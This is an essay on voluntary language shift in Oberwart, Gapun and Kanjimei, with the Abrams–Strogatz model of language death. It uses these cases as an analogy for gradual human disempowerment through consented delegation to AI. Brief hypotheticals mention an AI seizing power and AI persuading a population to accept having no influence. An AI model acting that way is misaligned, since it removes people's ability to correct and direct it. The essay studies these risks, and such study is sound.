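# Voluntary assimilation and the consensual, irreversible loss of human agency

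## The question and the ideas it rests on

Voluntary assimilation happens when members of a group choose, without direct force, to adopt another group's language or way of life. Linguists and anthropologists know it best from the loss of minority languages. Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now describe a similar possible future, in which people hand decisions to machines one at a time, each for a good reason, until humans have little influence over how the world goes. This raises the moral question of whether anyone has grounds to complain about the result if everyone agreed to every step.

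In a composite example, a couple in a market town who both grew up speaking a minority language switch to the majority language at home when their eldest child is three. They do not want the child to start behind, because school is taught in the majority language and the better jobs require it. Over the next few years, several neighbours with small children do the same. Nobody dislikes the old language. The grandparents go on using it, and the children understand them but answer in the majority language. When those children become parents, they know too little of the old language to pass it on. Sixty years after the couple's decision, nobody speaks it. No one in the town chose that outcome or was asked about it. *Language Shift as Cultural Reproduction* (Kulick, 1992) reports a stranger real case in Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea, where parents valued their language, wanted their children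 to learn it and could not understand why the children were not doing so.

Suppose a woman starts using an AI assistant to book trains and reorder groceries. It does this well, so she begins asking it for judgements, such as which of two job offers to accept or whether a builder's quote is fair. After a few years it also plans how much she should save, when she should move and what she should retrain for. She can refuse any of these plans but seldom does, and by now she would struggle to make one alone. Each handover saved her time, and most turned out well.

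Delegation of this kind need not be a loss. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes rational delegation, in which a person either keeps the ability or knows what she has given up, from what it calls preference inversion. In preference inversion, a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. The woman with the assistant probably meets the first two conditions. Whether she meets the third depends on what she would admit if asked.

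Her habits become a social matter when enough other people share them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which AI shapes individual decisions, those decisions accumulate into norms, and the resulting human behaviour supplies data for training later models. It also cautions that people rely on machines in different ways. Some trust them too much, and others stop using them after seeing one mistake.

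### The basic terms

*Language shift* (Karnopp, 2023) defines language shift as a community's change from one language to another in all situations and domains. A domain is an area of life, and the linguist Joshua Fishman began with five: family, education, employment, friendship and religion. The term applies equally well to areas in which people make decisions, such as household money, medical treatment or hiring. Communities usually go through a bilingual period, and in a common model the whole shift takes three generations. The pace varies widely, though. Karnopp mentions Dutch migrants in New Zealand who changed their main language within one generation, and groups such as the Amish in the United States who have kept theirs for far longer.

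Transmission is the passing of a language, skill or practice from one generation to the next. It matters more than the number of speakers, because a language that a hundred thousand adults speak but no children learn is dying out. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), by an expert group at the United Nations' cultural agency, grades transmission largely by the age of the youngest speakers. The scale runs from "safe", where every generation speaks the language, to "extinct". Its intermediate stages include those where the youngest speakers are mostly parents, then grandparents, then great-grandparents. The market town moves down this scale even if no adult there forgets any of the language.

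Voluntary assimilation excludes direct force, but it can still happen under pressure. According to UNESCO, many indigenous peoples give up their languages in the hope of escaping discrimination, earning a living or moving up in society, and a community's low opinion of its own language often comes from outside pressure. A choice can therefore count as voluntary even if the people making it would never have done so on fairer terms.

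Human agency is people's practical ability to form aims, affect what happens and revise the arrangements they live under. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls it "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) holds that agency requires people to be able, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. It does not require them to supervise every action or understand every part of the infrastructure they rely on. Airline passengers, for example, do not lose agency in this sense because they cannot fly the plane, but the public would lose it if it could no longer change the rules for airlines.

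Individual agency can also grow while collective agency shrinks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, puts both under one heading, which covers key decisions that people delegate to AI as well as the feeling of being unable to shape one's own life. But Boudreaux reports that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he couldn't before. He worries about how groups decide, because thousands or millions of sensible delegations could add up to a situation in which, as he told RAND, no human is really deciding anything.

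A change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would involve hardship or delay that those affected could not realistically bear. Strict impossibility is rarer. A community with official support can reverse a language shift that is still under way, and Karnopp treats the shift as normally irreversible only at an advanced stage, when a new generation has largely replaced its parents' language. For AI, Boudreaux points to mostly practical obstacles: people might lack the skills to resume making decisions themselves, and removing AI from every institution that depends on it would be slow and expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who claims that a disruption is permanent to explain why restoration would stay out of reach, which takes more evidence than showing that the disruption has lasted a long time.

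### Three losses that are easy to confuse

A community can lose a way of life while its members prosper, as happens in the market town. The grandchildren have jobs, votes and a language in which they can argue about what was lost. If someone made good recordings of the old language, they could even start evening classes in it. But they lack a particular inheritance and whatever knowledge of history and the local landscape went with it. UNESCO counts such knowledge as irrecoverable once a language is extinct.

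People can also survive, and even live comfortably, while losing the ability to steer the economy, the state or the culture around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen as AI replaces human participation step by step. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice, because economic growth might look excellent throughout. The woman with the assistant is at most near the beginning of such a process. She has handed over much of her own life, but the public can still change the terms on which anyone uses AI.

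Replacement goes further because it changes who exists. A successor is a being that takes over the place humans now hold, such as an augmented human, an AI, or an upload (a computer emulation of a human mind). Replacement could follow a catastrophe, but it could also happen peacefully if parents in each generation chose enhancements for their children until their descendants had little in common with people now alive. Whether that would be a loss depends on what one wants to continue. Sienicki and Sienicki class the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe because they assume it would end humanity's prospects. They concede that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define continuity and classify the outcome differently.

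One of these losses can occur without another, though they are easy to confuse. The townspeople lost their language and kept their political rights. A population could keep all its languages, songs and festivals and have no say in anything important. Successors might preserve much of human culture after the last human had died. Voluntary language shift is direct evidence only about the loss of a way of life, so using it to reason about control or replacement requires a further argument about what the processes have in common.

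### The consent argument

Here, an outcome is legitimate if no one has a justified complaint about how it came about. Political philosophers usually apply the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them. The wider sense suits changes like language shift, which may happen without a decision by any institution.

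Sociologists who follow Max Weber call a regime legitimate when people believe it has the right to rule. That sense would be a poor guide here because, if AI systems persuaded a population to be content with having no influence, the contentment alone would make the arrangement legitimate. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, similarly objects that the Weberian view would let a government manufacture its own legitimacy through indoctrination.

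The argument that runs from consent to a legitimate outcome has three premises:

1. Each step is chosen voluntarily by those who take it.
2. A step so chosen wrongs no one.
3. If no step wrongs anyone, the outcome is legitimate.

The conclusion is that the outcome is legitimate, whether it is a dead language or a world that humans no longer run. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

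Whether premise 1 is true is mostly a matter of fact, once it is clear what "voluntary" means. Simmons holds that a person can bind herself by an unwise choice, but not by one made under conditions that leave her unfree or uninformed. It can be hard to tell which kind of choice someone has made. The couple in the market town switched languages so that their child would not fall behind at school, yet UNESCO regards it as convincingly shown that becoming bilingual need not weaken a child's command of the official language. The parents may have made an informed choice and weighed things badly, or they may have lacked the one fact that would have changed their minds.

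Premise 2 draws on the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which holds that a person who validly consents to something is not wronged by it. *The Volenti Maxim* (2020) states the principle in roughly this form before arguing that it has exceptions. The premise is also broader than the maxim, because under it a voluntary step wrongs no one, including people who had no part in it. A defender therefore needs a further claim about bystanders, usually that some choices fall within a person's own rights. For example, the couple do not need the neighbours' permission to speak as they like at their own table.

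Premise 3 extends the verdict on single steps to the whole they add up to. Some respected theories in political philosophy similarly judge an arrangement by how it came about. Robert Nozick tried to show that a minimal state could arise from anarchy without violating anyone's rights. On Simmons's reading, Nozick also held that an actual state is legitimate only if its history of dealings with its subjects is morally acceptable. The consent argument applies a similar historical test to changes that nobody planned.

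The argument is stronger than it may look to someone who cares about dying languages. Rejecting it for the market town seems to imply that the parents should have put the language ahead of what they believed were their child's interests, or that someone else should have decided for them. Even UNESCO, which wants languages to survive, accepts that "it is the speakers, not outsiders, who maintain or abandon languages". The argument is similarly persuasive for AI. If a woman may let an accountant manage her savings, it is not obvious what objection anyone could have to her letting a machine do it, or to a million other people doing the same.

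### Legitimate outcomes and good ones

Even if the consent argument succeeds, it does not show that the outcome is good. Simmons draws a corresponding distinction for states. Justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and that people are better off with it than without it, while showing that a particular state is legitimate requires examining its actual interactions with the people it governs. If an invader imposed a small, fair-minded government by force, that government might be the kind of state worth having, but it would still lack the right to rule.

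Whether an outcome is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is good. If every family in the market town had known exactly where the change was leading, had faced no pressure and had switched languages anyway, and their grandchildren bitterly regretted it, the result might be legitimate but bad. If the authorities had instead beaten children for speaking the old language at school, and the grandchildren were prosperous and glad to have grown up with the majority language, the result might be good on balance but illegitimate. The same would apply if an AI system seized power and then governed wisely.

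Philosophers disagree about how separate legitimacy is from goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts John Rawls and Philip Pettit on the related question of justice. Rawls holds that a legitimate institution can be unjust, but a just one is always legitimate. Pettit agrees that a legitimate institution can be unjust, but thinks a just one can also be illegitimate, because a state might impose a just social order in an improper way. As Simmons interprets John Locke, people cannot bind themselves to an immoral arrangement, so a bad enough outcome would invalidate their consent to it. Goodness and legitimacy are therefore separate questions for the consent argument, but its defender may not be able to ignore goodness entirely when arguing for legitimacy.

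### What a historical model can and cannot do

Language shift is useful here mainly because it shows how choices that make sense for each household can remove something the households had jointly, without a malicious actor, a vote or a single moment of decision. Such cases are counterexamples to the view that a large loss could not come about in this way.

The history also suggests what to measure. Linguists assess a language's decline while it still has speakers, by asking whether children are learning it and in which domains people still use it. The equivalent measures for AI would be whether young people still learn to do a task unaided and how many areas of decision-making have moved to machines. Boudreaux suggested similar measures to RAND: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. No single measure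 would be enough. UNESCO uses nine factors to assess languages, warns against relying on any one of them, and adds that even a language graded "safe" can stop being passed on at any time.

The historical record cannot give the probability that humans will lose their influence to AI. UNESCO estimated in 2003 that dominant languages might replace about 90 per cent of all languages by the end of this century, but that figure concerns only languages, and nobody has a comparable set of civilisations that adopted advanced AI from which to calculate a rate. Even for languages, the record does not yield a general law, since Karnopp finds no single condition that produces the same pattern in every contact situation. Sienicki and Sienicki are similarly cautious about AI, arguing that the transfer of authority to machines, the erosion of agency and the loss of any realistic way back each need separate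 evidence.

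## How two communities gave up their languages

The couple in the market town were invented, but fieldworkers have closely described two real communities that went through something similar. One is Oberwart, a town in eastern Austria, and the other is Gapun, the village in Papua New Guinea whose parents could not understand why their children weren't learning the local language. People in Oberwart wanted a different kind of life and gave up their language along with their old way of living, whereas in Gapun it is hard to find anyone who chose to lose the language.

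### Oberwart, one conversation at a time

Oberwart belonged to Hungary until 1921, when the peace settlement after the First World War gave the surrounding province, Burgenland, to Austria. Its Hungarian speakers had lived among German-speaking villages since the sixteenth century, and it had become common for them to speak both languages. Most were peasants who farmed to feed themselves. After the Second World War the town grew into a commercial centre, German speakers who knew no Hungarian moved in, and local people found industrial jobs. By 1972 only about a third of the bilingual population lived by farming alone.

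Gal (1978), in *Peasant Men Can't Get Wives*, reports on fieldwork from 1974. She asked 32 bilingual people, 18 women and 14 men, which language they used with eleven kinds of listener: God, the grandparents' generation, black-market customers, parents, friends, siblings, spouses, children, government officials, grandchildren and doctors. She was interested in conversations between bilinguals, who could have used either language. Since people often misreport their own speech, she also observed which language they spoke, and her observations agreed with the questionnaire about 86 per cent of the time for men and 90 per cent for women.

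The answers followed an unusually consistent order. A person who spoke only German to one kind of listener almost always did the same with everyone further along the list, and a person who spoke only Hungarian to a listener almost always did so with everyone earlier on it. A 14-year-old girl spoke Hungarian to God, both languages with her grandparents' generation, and German with her parents, friends and siblings. A 64-year-old woman spoke Hungarian with everybody, including the doctor. About one answer in twenty broke the pattern.

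From this Gal worked out how the change proceeds. With each kind of listener, people start by using only Hungarian. Then they use both languages, often within one short exchange, which the townspeople called speaking "as it comes". Finally they use only German, and by then they have usually started mixing the languages in some other relationship. Nobody has to stop speaking Hungarian on a particular day. A young woman who has started mixing German into talk with her parents still speaks Hungarian to her grandmother, and she has no obvious reason to think that anything has ended.

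In Oberwart, the relationship between two people predicted which language they spoke together. Place and purpose mattered much less than one might expect, so it made little difference whether they met at home or in a shop. Domains of language use there depended more on who people were talking to than on where they were.

Gal also wanted to know why some people had moved further along the list than others. She recorded everyone each informant spoke to over about a week, and counted how many of these contacts lived in households that kept pigs or cows, which was the local test of who was a peasant. The share ranged from 13 to 94 per cent. People with more peasant contacts used Hungarian with more kinds of listener, and in most cases a person's contacts predicted their choice of language better than their own occupation did.

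Gal also ranked the informants by age and by how much Hungarian they used, then measured how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The match was 0.93 for women and 0.69 for men. When peasant contacts replaced age, it was 0.74 for women and 0.78 for men. So men's language depended about as much on their contacts as on their age, while women's depended more on their age.

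The youngest women account for much of this difference. Young men who spent their time among peasants still used a good deal of Hungarian. Young women used equally little whether or not they spent their time among peasants, and less than anyone else in the bilingual community.

Gal's sample was small, at thirty-two people, and she did not choose it to represent the town. She deliberately included old people who had never been fully involved in farming and young people who were, to separate the effect of age from the effect of the company people kept. This suited her purpose, but picking people from the whole range of a trait also tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. The 0.93 is good evidence that age mattered a great deal for women, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much it mattered across the town.

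She also couldn't watch the change happen, so she compared people of different ages in 1974 and treated the speech of the old as evidence of how people used to speak. The inference fails if every generation prefers German in its youth and returns to Hungarian in middle age. Gal cited historical work on the town to rule this out. Census figures that she published later, and that Oshima (2010) reproduces, also suggest a real decline, from 3,138 Hungarian speakers among 4,103 residents in 1920 to 2,176 among 4,833 in 1934. But the border moved between the two counts, and some people may have left, or answered the census differently, for political reasons. The figures also predate the post-war jobs that greatly changed the lives of the women Gal met.

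### Why young women left peasant life

By the 1970s, people in Oberwart had come to associate Hungarian with farming, which young people no longer respected, and German with paid work and the money it brought. Young workers would say, in Hungarian, that only the old peasants spoke Hungarian, though they knew this was not literally true. Parents boasted that their children's German showed no trace of Hungarian, whereas earlier generations had simply aimed to speak both languages.

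Young men had some reasons to stay on the land. A farmer took no orders from strangers, and tractors and combine harvesters had made his work much lighter. A farmer's wife got little of either benefit. She milked, fed the pigs, hoed, and planted and dug potatoes, then did the housework in the evening, often under the authority of her mother-in-law. Machines that would have spared her work existed, but peasant households always bought the men's machines first. A silo would have helped her most, because cattle fed from it don't need root crops, but no family built one before buying a combine. According to a figure Gal cites, wives on small farms in Germany in 1964 worked on average seventeen hours a week more than their husbands.

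A woman who married a worker had a house and a kitchen garden to look after, and perhaps a part-time job. Electric stoves and washing machines were among the first things such couples bought. Mothers advised their daughters not to marry peasants, and people in the town agreed that "peasant lads can't get women". It is hard to see what information would have changed a young woman's mind, since she was right about the work each kind of marriage involved.

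Gal used the town's marriage register to check whether women acted on these views. The table gives the percentage of marriages in which both partners came from Oberwart's bilingual community.

| Period | All bilingual people | Bilingual peasant men |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–40 | 71% | 87% |
| 1941–60 | 65% | 54% |
| 1961–72 | 32% | 0% |

Before the Second World War, peasant men were more likely than other bilinguals to marry within the community. By the 1960s none of them did. Those who married found wives in nearby villages where people spoke only German and did not look down on farming. Gal calls these men a small group, so the figure of zero may be based on few marriages, but the decline over sixty years is clear enough.

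These marriages did more to keep the next generation from learning Hungarian than the women's own speech could have. When one parent in Oberwart spoke only German, the children rarely if ever learned Hungarian, whichever parent it was. The young men who still farmed were the most likely to use Hungarian every day, and they were now also the most likely to have a wife who couldn't understand it. So the men with the most use for Hungarian often had children who didn't speak it, partly because local women had turned them down for reasons unrelated to language.

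Hungarian survived in the area. According to Oshima, 6,641 people in Burgenland, about 2.3 per cent of the province, declared themselves Hungarian speakers in the 2001 census. Millions more live over the border, so an Oberwart family that regrets the change can find teachers, books and television. The language of Gapun has no comparable speakers or resources elsewhere.

### Gapun, where nobody decided

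Gapun lies about ten kilometres from Papua New Guinea's northern coast, among rainforest and sago swamps, two hours by foot and canoe from the nearest village. Kulick did fieldwork there for fifteen months between March 1986 and July 1987 to find out why such an isolated village was losing its language. *Growing up monolingual in a multilingual community*, his chapter on the village's children, reports that Gapun had experienced none of the usual pressures to give up a language. It had no industry and only a marginal cash economy, hardly anyone had left, and few outsiders had arrived.

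The language, Taiap (Tayap in later writing), had 89 fluent speakers in 1987, counting those who lived elsewhere. No child under ten actively used it. The children spoke Tok Pisin, an English-based language that arose among plantation labourers in the nineteenth century and is now the most widely spoken in the country. Mixed marriages partly explain the shift in Oberwart but not in Gapun, where both partners in ten of the sixteen married couples had grown up in the village speaking Taiap. Kulick found no one who had consciously decided to stop passing the language on.

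His explanation begins with the villagers' idea of a person. They believed that everyone has two sides. One is *hed*, the Tok Pisin word for head, which covers wilfulness, pride and a refusal to be told what to do. The other is *save*, which means knowledge and is unrelated to the English word "save". It includes knowing how to do things, how to get along with others, when to compromise and what one owes to relatives. Adults expected children to learn to hold down their *hed* and show their *save*.

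So babies were all *hed*. Villagers credited infants as young as two months with a first word in Taiap that meant roughly "I'm getting out of here", soon followed by the Taiap for "I'm sick of this" and "stop it". Men also attributed *hed* to women, and pointed to the *kros*, a loud and obscene monologue that an offended woman would shout from inside her house for the whole village to hear. Men claimed more *save* for themselves and displayed it in speeches in the men's house, where a good orator smoothed over quarrels and persuaded everyone that they agreed.

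Villagers had originally expressed both sides of the self in Taiap. Around the start of the First World War, two men brought Tok Pisin home after three years' labour on a plantation. Other men learned it the same way, and for about thirty years almost all its speakers in the village were men. Villagers thought it was white people's own language, and so a way to the knowledge behind white people's wealth. When a Catholic missionary began visiting in the late 1940s, Tok Pisin also became the language of worship and the Bible, and villagers strongly suspected that people spoke it in Heaven.

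Kulick regards the men's speeches as crucial. Orators used Tok Pisin to show that they understood the Church, schooling and business, so choosing that language became a way to display *save*. Taiap was already tied to the land, the ancestors and the matrilineal clans. Women spoke more of it than men did, and they shouted their *kroses* in it. In contrast to Tok Pisin, it came to suggest *hed* and backwardness. Villagers never spoke badly of Taiap itself, but many times a day they had a reason to prefer Tok Pisin, which made them sound considerate and well informed.

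Adults could have gone on like this for a long time and still raised children who spoke Taiap. They stopped raising Taiap speakers because of the way they talked to children. Language Hat's *How a Language Dies* quotes a passage on this from Kulick's 2019 book, *A Death in the Rainforest*. Adults in Gapun don't spend much time talking to small children, and they don't believe that toddlers learn by being taught. But once a child is old enough to help with a new baby, the mother starts giving orders, such as to fetch firewood or climb a tree for betel nut. By the time women were used to speaking Tok Pisin, they were giving more and more of these orders in it. Men had learned Tok Pisin from overseers who gave them orders, and had been ordering boys and wives about in it for decades.

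A mother who told her son in Tok Pisin to fetch firewood could have said it in Taiap, but she was thinking about the firewood and probably didn't notice that she had chosen a language. Thousands of such remarks gave the child most of what he needed to learn Tok Pisin and little practice in anything else.

The account of *hed* and *save* is one anthropologist's interpretation of one very small village. It is coherent and explains something that the standard causes do not, but no one can test whether Gapun's children would have spoken Taiap if there had been no orators. The evidence about who spoke which language is stronger than the evidence about what speaking it meant to them.

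### What became of the children

In 1987 it was still possible that Gapun's children would take up Taiap when they were older. Arnold (2024) describes a pattern in which children understand the local language but speak only a common regional one, then begin to speak the local language as adults. A visitor who tested only the children in such a place would wrongly conclude that the local language was dying. Gal faced the same difficulty in Oberwart, and the surest way to resolve it is to return when the children are older and see which language they speak.

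Kulick went back repeatedly over three decades. In an excerpt from his 2019 book, published by Literary Hub as *Why Does a Language Die*, he counts about 45 speakers in a village that had grown to about 200 people. He expects the language to be gone within fifty years. It never had many speakers, perhaps 150 at its height, but it had lasted for centuries at that size, so small numbers alone don't explain its decline.

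On later visits, Kulick asked young villagers to tell him stories in Taiap. Surprisingly, nearly all of those over eighteen could do it, many with relatives beside them to supply words and verb endings. Some were very good. Far Outliers' *Hidden Language Skills* (2021), which reprints the passage, includes the case of Ormbes, a twenty-five-year-old man who told an almost flawless story about spearing a pig. His wife, who had known him all her life and been married to him for ten years, had laughed and told Kulick that her husband didn't speak Taiap.

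People like Ormbes understood their elders' Taiap and answered in Tok Pisin. Kulick could find no existing term for them, so he called them "passive active bilinguals". Some young people in Gapun could speak Taiap but never did, which complicates the usual explanation that a language disappears because young people can't speak it. Because they never used it, their ability was no use to their own children. Anyone listening to village conversation would have concluded that these young adults had lost the language. Testing them in private would have revealed their ability, but made Taiap seem in better health than it was.

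Less fluent speakers were losing parts of Taiap in a fairly regular order, described in a passage from the same book that Far Outliers' *Stages of Language Attrition* (2021) reprints. Young speakers first lost the ability to build long verbs that express ideas like "she intends to carry him down on her shoulders" in a single word. They next lost the constructions for phrases like "the pig that I speared yesterday", along with most verbs of motion. Still younger speakers used a smaller range of tenses. The youngest could no longer make verbs agree with their subjects and objects, and filled gaps in vocabulary with Tok Pisin words. All of the 1980s children had grown up with some Taiap, but they either knew it incompletely or didn't use it.

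Kulick's later work also complicates the claim that villagers valued the language. Dobrin and Kulick (2026), in *They don't see a problem*, report that people in many parts of Papua New Guinea know that their languages are disappearing and are largely indifferent. Kulick took thirty years to finish a Taiap dictionary, but when he brought copies to Gapun, the villagers paged through them dutifully and put them aside. Some older speakers elsewhere in the country lament the decline, but few people of any age seem ready to do anything about it.

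Feelings may have changed between 1987 and the arrival of the dictionary, but they may not have. A parent can sincerely want her child to speak Taiap and still not want it enough to change how she talks, particularly if she doesn't believe that children learn by being taught. Dobrin and Kulick suggest that people in these communities have long prized languages for the relationships they open up. On that view, Tok Pisin offers far more than Taiap could. SAPIENS's *What's Left Unsaid When a Language Dies*, a review of the 2019 book, goes further and says that the villagers themselves encouraged Tok Pisin because they wanted change more than they wanted tradition to continue.

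That was still not a decision to give up Taiap. Gapun's people had always learned other languages. Old villagers whom Kulick met in the 1980s spoke two neighbouring languages confidently and understood one or two more, and nobody had lost Taiap by learning them. The villagers had little reason to expect Tok Pisin to be different. But it first displaced the neighbouring languages, which people no longer needed to talk to their neighbours, and then displaced Taiap. Within four generations, most children in this once multilingual village spoke only Tok Pisin.

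### How far other villages bear this out

Gapun is part of a wider decline in Papua New Guinea's indigenous languages. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* (Kik, Adamec and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 6,190 secondary-school students who between them had 392 indigenous languages. About 58 per cent of the students called themselves fluent in an indigenous language, and they said the same of about 91 per cent of their parents. Only 15 per cent of young people attend secondary school, and those who do are more urban. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that about 74 per cent of all 18- to 20-year-olds were fluent. That is still a steep drop in one generation, though it rests on students' ratings of themselves and their parents. The survey also supports what Gal found about marriage. Where the parents had different first languages,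 16 per cent of families used an indigenous language at home, compared with 38 per cent where the parents shared one.

Kanjimei, another remote village in the same province, is a harder test of Kulick's explanation. Its 500 or so people speak a language called Awiakay. *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush* (Hoenigman and Si, 2026) draws on Hoenigman's visits since 2004. That year, the villagers used Tok Pisin in church, in public speeches and to give orders, especially short instructions to children. Kulick described the same habits in Gapun. Yet every child in Kanjimei was fluent in Awiakay, and children continued to learn it first until at least 2018.

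Then a gold rush began in 2020. More than a thousand outsiders arrived, families moved into the mining camps for long periods, and everyone used Tok Pisin daily. By 2025 the small children could no longer communicate in Awiakay. The same researcher saw this change happen, so it doesn't have to be inferred from age differences.

The Kanjimei case suggests that speeches and orders in Tok Pisin are not enough on their own to end transmission, at least within about fifteen years. Perhaps they weaken a language and a later shock ends it. Or perhaps Gapun's ideas about *hed* and *save* had an effect there that the same habits didn't have in Kanjimei. Two villages are too few to show which explanation is right. *A tale of three languages* (Dye and Dye, 2012) gives a further reason for caution. In Wagu, a small village the study followed for more than forty years, one language died, a second gradually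 declined and a third survived against the odds.

### A life chosen and a loss nobody chose

The women of Oberwart made a real choice about how to live. They knew the daily lives of both peasants' wives and workers' wives, and they picked the better one. Losing Hungarian was a side effect, but they could probably foresee it, since people in the town talked openly about whose children were "totally German already". If anyone had asked a young woman in 1974 whether she accepted that her children might not speak Hungarian, she could have given an informed answer, and it might well have been yes.

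The same question would have puzzled a mother in Gapun, who wanted her children to speak Taiap and thought they would. Her choices, such as learning Tok Pisin and using it when she wanted to sound sensible, were not meant as steps towards anything, and none was large enough to stop and think about. She lived in the same house and ate the same sago throughout, so she never had separate Taiap-speaking and Tok Pisin-speaking lives to compare.

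Women were central to the change in both places. In Oberwart they led the move to German, while in Gapun they took up Tok Pisin a generation after the men. In both communities, the children's language changed once their mothers' had. This happened in Oberwart because men married women who spoke only German, and in Gapun because women who spoke Taiap perfectly well had begun giving orders in Tok Pisin. Gapun's men had already used Tok Pisin for thirty years, but that had not been enough to change the children's language.

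Outright coercion contributed to other language losses but explains little in either of these, so both seem to satisfy the first premise of the consent argument, that people took each step voluntarily, though in different senses. An Oberwart bride consented to a way of life whose consequences for the language were easy to see. A Gapun mother voluntarily sent a child for firewood, but she neither foresaw nor wanted the end of Taiap, and she was still hoping it would not happen. Anyone who says that she thereby consented to it has to explain how a person can agree to such an outcome.

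## When individual choices tip a language towards extinction

The village of Gapun may have passed a tipping point after which its language, Taiap, became hard to save, though no one there could have named the year. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change continues on its own unless something outside reverses it. Since 2003, mathematicians and physicists have studied how ordinary choices between two languages could create such a threshold, and when both languages would survive instead.

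### One equation for two languages

*Modelling the dynamics of language death* (Abrams and Strogatz, 2003) sets out the model that most later work extends. In this model, everyone speaks exactly one of two languages, and any two people are equally likely to meet. People are more likely to switch to a language if it has many speakers and high status, meaning it offers its speakers good social or economic opportunities.

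Let x be the share of people who speak one of the languages, say the old language of the market town. Its status is s, a number between 0 and 1, and the other language has status 1 − s. The share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = c[(1 − x)·x^a·s − x·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)]

The first term in the brackets represents people taking up the old language. The share of the population who don't speak it is 1 − x, and their readiness to switch depends on how many people already speak it (x^a) and on its status (s). The second term represents people leaving the old language, and has the same form with the two languages swapped. The constant c affects how fast the change happens, but not which language survives.

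The exponent a sets how a language's attraction depends on its share of speakers. When a is 1, a language attracts people in proportion to that share, as if everyone occasionally copied a person chosen at random. When a is above 1, a small language attracts fewer people than its share would suggest, and when a is below 1, it attracts more. With a at 1.31, for example, a language spoken by a tenth of the population attracts people at about half the rate it would if a were 1.

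Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to figures for endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. Across the regions, the average value of *a* was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and they were surprised that it varied so little. In the cases they plotted, the status of the declining language ranged from 0.26, for Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, to 0.46.

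Some of the data were indirect. Where Abrams and Strogatz lacked a series of censuses, they used a single one and compared age groups, as Gal did in Oberwart. They reconstructed the history of Quechua from the proportion of Catholic masses held in that language.

### Where the threshold lies

The share of speakers stops changing when as many people join the language as leave it, so that the two terms in the brackets are equal. That is true if nobody speaks the language or if everybody does. To find any other balance point, divide both terms by x(1 − x) and rearrange:

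(x∗/(1 − x∗))^(a − 1) = (1 − s)/s

Here x∗ is the threshold share of speakers, at which as many people join the old language as leave it. Suppose that a is above 1 and the old language's share is slightly above x∗. The old language then attracts people a little more strongly than it would at x∗, and its rival attracts them a little less, so more people join than leave and the share rises further. If the share starts slightly below x∗, more people leave than join and it keeps falling. A town exactly at x∗ would stay there only until something disturbed it, such as one family moving away.

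When a is below 1, the share returns to x∗ from either side and both languages survive. Vazquez, Castelló and San Miguel (2010) showed in *Agent Based Models of Language Competition* that the behaviour changes exactly at a = 1, where the language with higher status always replaces the other, however few speakers it starts with.

The table gives the share of speakers a language needs to grow. The middle column uses the average a from the 42 regions, and the outer columns use values one standard deviation below and above it.

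| Status of the language (s) | a = 1.06 | a = 1.31 | a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 97% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.40 | over 99% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.35 | over 99% | 88% | 75% |

Suppose 70 per cent of the market town speaks the old language, which has a status of 0.45. With a at 1.31, the threshold is 66 per cent, so the language is slowly gaining speakers. Then a large employer starts hiring only people who speak the other language, and the old one's status falls to 0.40. This raises the threshold to 79 per cent, so the old language is now heading for extinction, although nobody has given it up yet.

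The early part of such a decline would be very hard to see. Isern and Fort (2014), in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, refitted the equation to the Quechua data and to the figures for all of Wales, and found that c was between 0.14 and 0.15 a year in both. If c is 0.14, then in a town of 10,000 people where 7,500 speak a language with a status of 0.40, about 96 people would take up the language in the first year and 102 would give it up. The share of speakers would take nearly fifty years to fall from 75 to 70 per cent, but only about sixty to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. For the first half-century, a careful observer could easily mistake the trend for ordinary variation, and nobody who gave up the language would have reason to think their own choice had tipped the balance.

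Delay also makes the decline harder to stop. Suppose the employer reverses its policy after about forty years, when the share in the first example has fallen from 70 to 60 per cent. Status returns to 0.45, but the threshold at that status is 66 per cent, so the language keeps declining. To stop declining, it would now need a status of about 0.47, which is higher than it had before the policy.

These figures are sensitive to a. At a status of 0.40, the threshold ranges from 67 per cent to over 99 per cent as a varies within one standard deviation of its average. The equation shows how a language that most people speak could still die out, but it can't give a reliable threshold for a real town.

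### Adding bilinguals and children

Critics object mainly that the model leaves out bilinguals, geography and generations. In Oberwart and Gapun, people became bilingual long before anyone stopped speaking the old language, and the decisive change came when children no longer learned it. Abrams and Strogatz knew that bilingual societies exist, but argued that these had generally consisted of two separate populations that had only recently begun to mix.

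Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added a bilingual group to the model while studying Galician and Spanish in north-west Spain. In their version, some people who take up a new language keep the old one, and are more likely to do so if the two languages are similar. Both languages can then survive if they are similar enough. The original equation corresponds to the extreme case in which speakers of the two languages can't understand each other at all.

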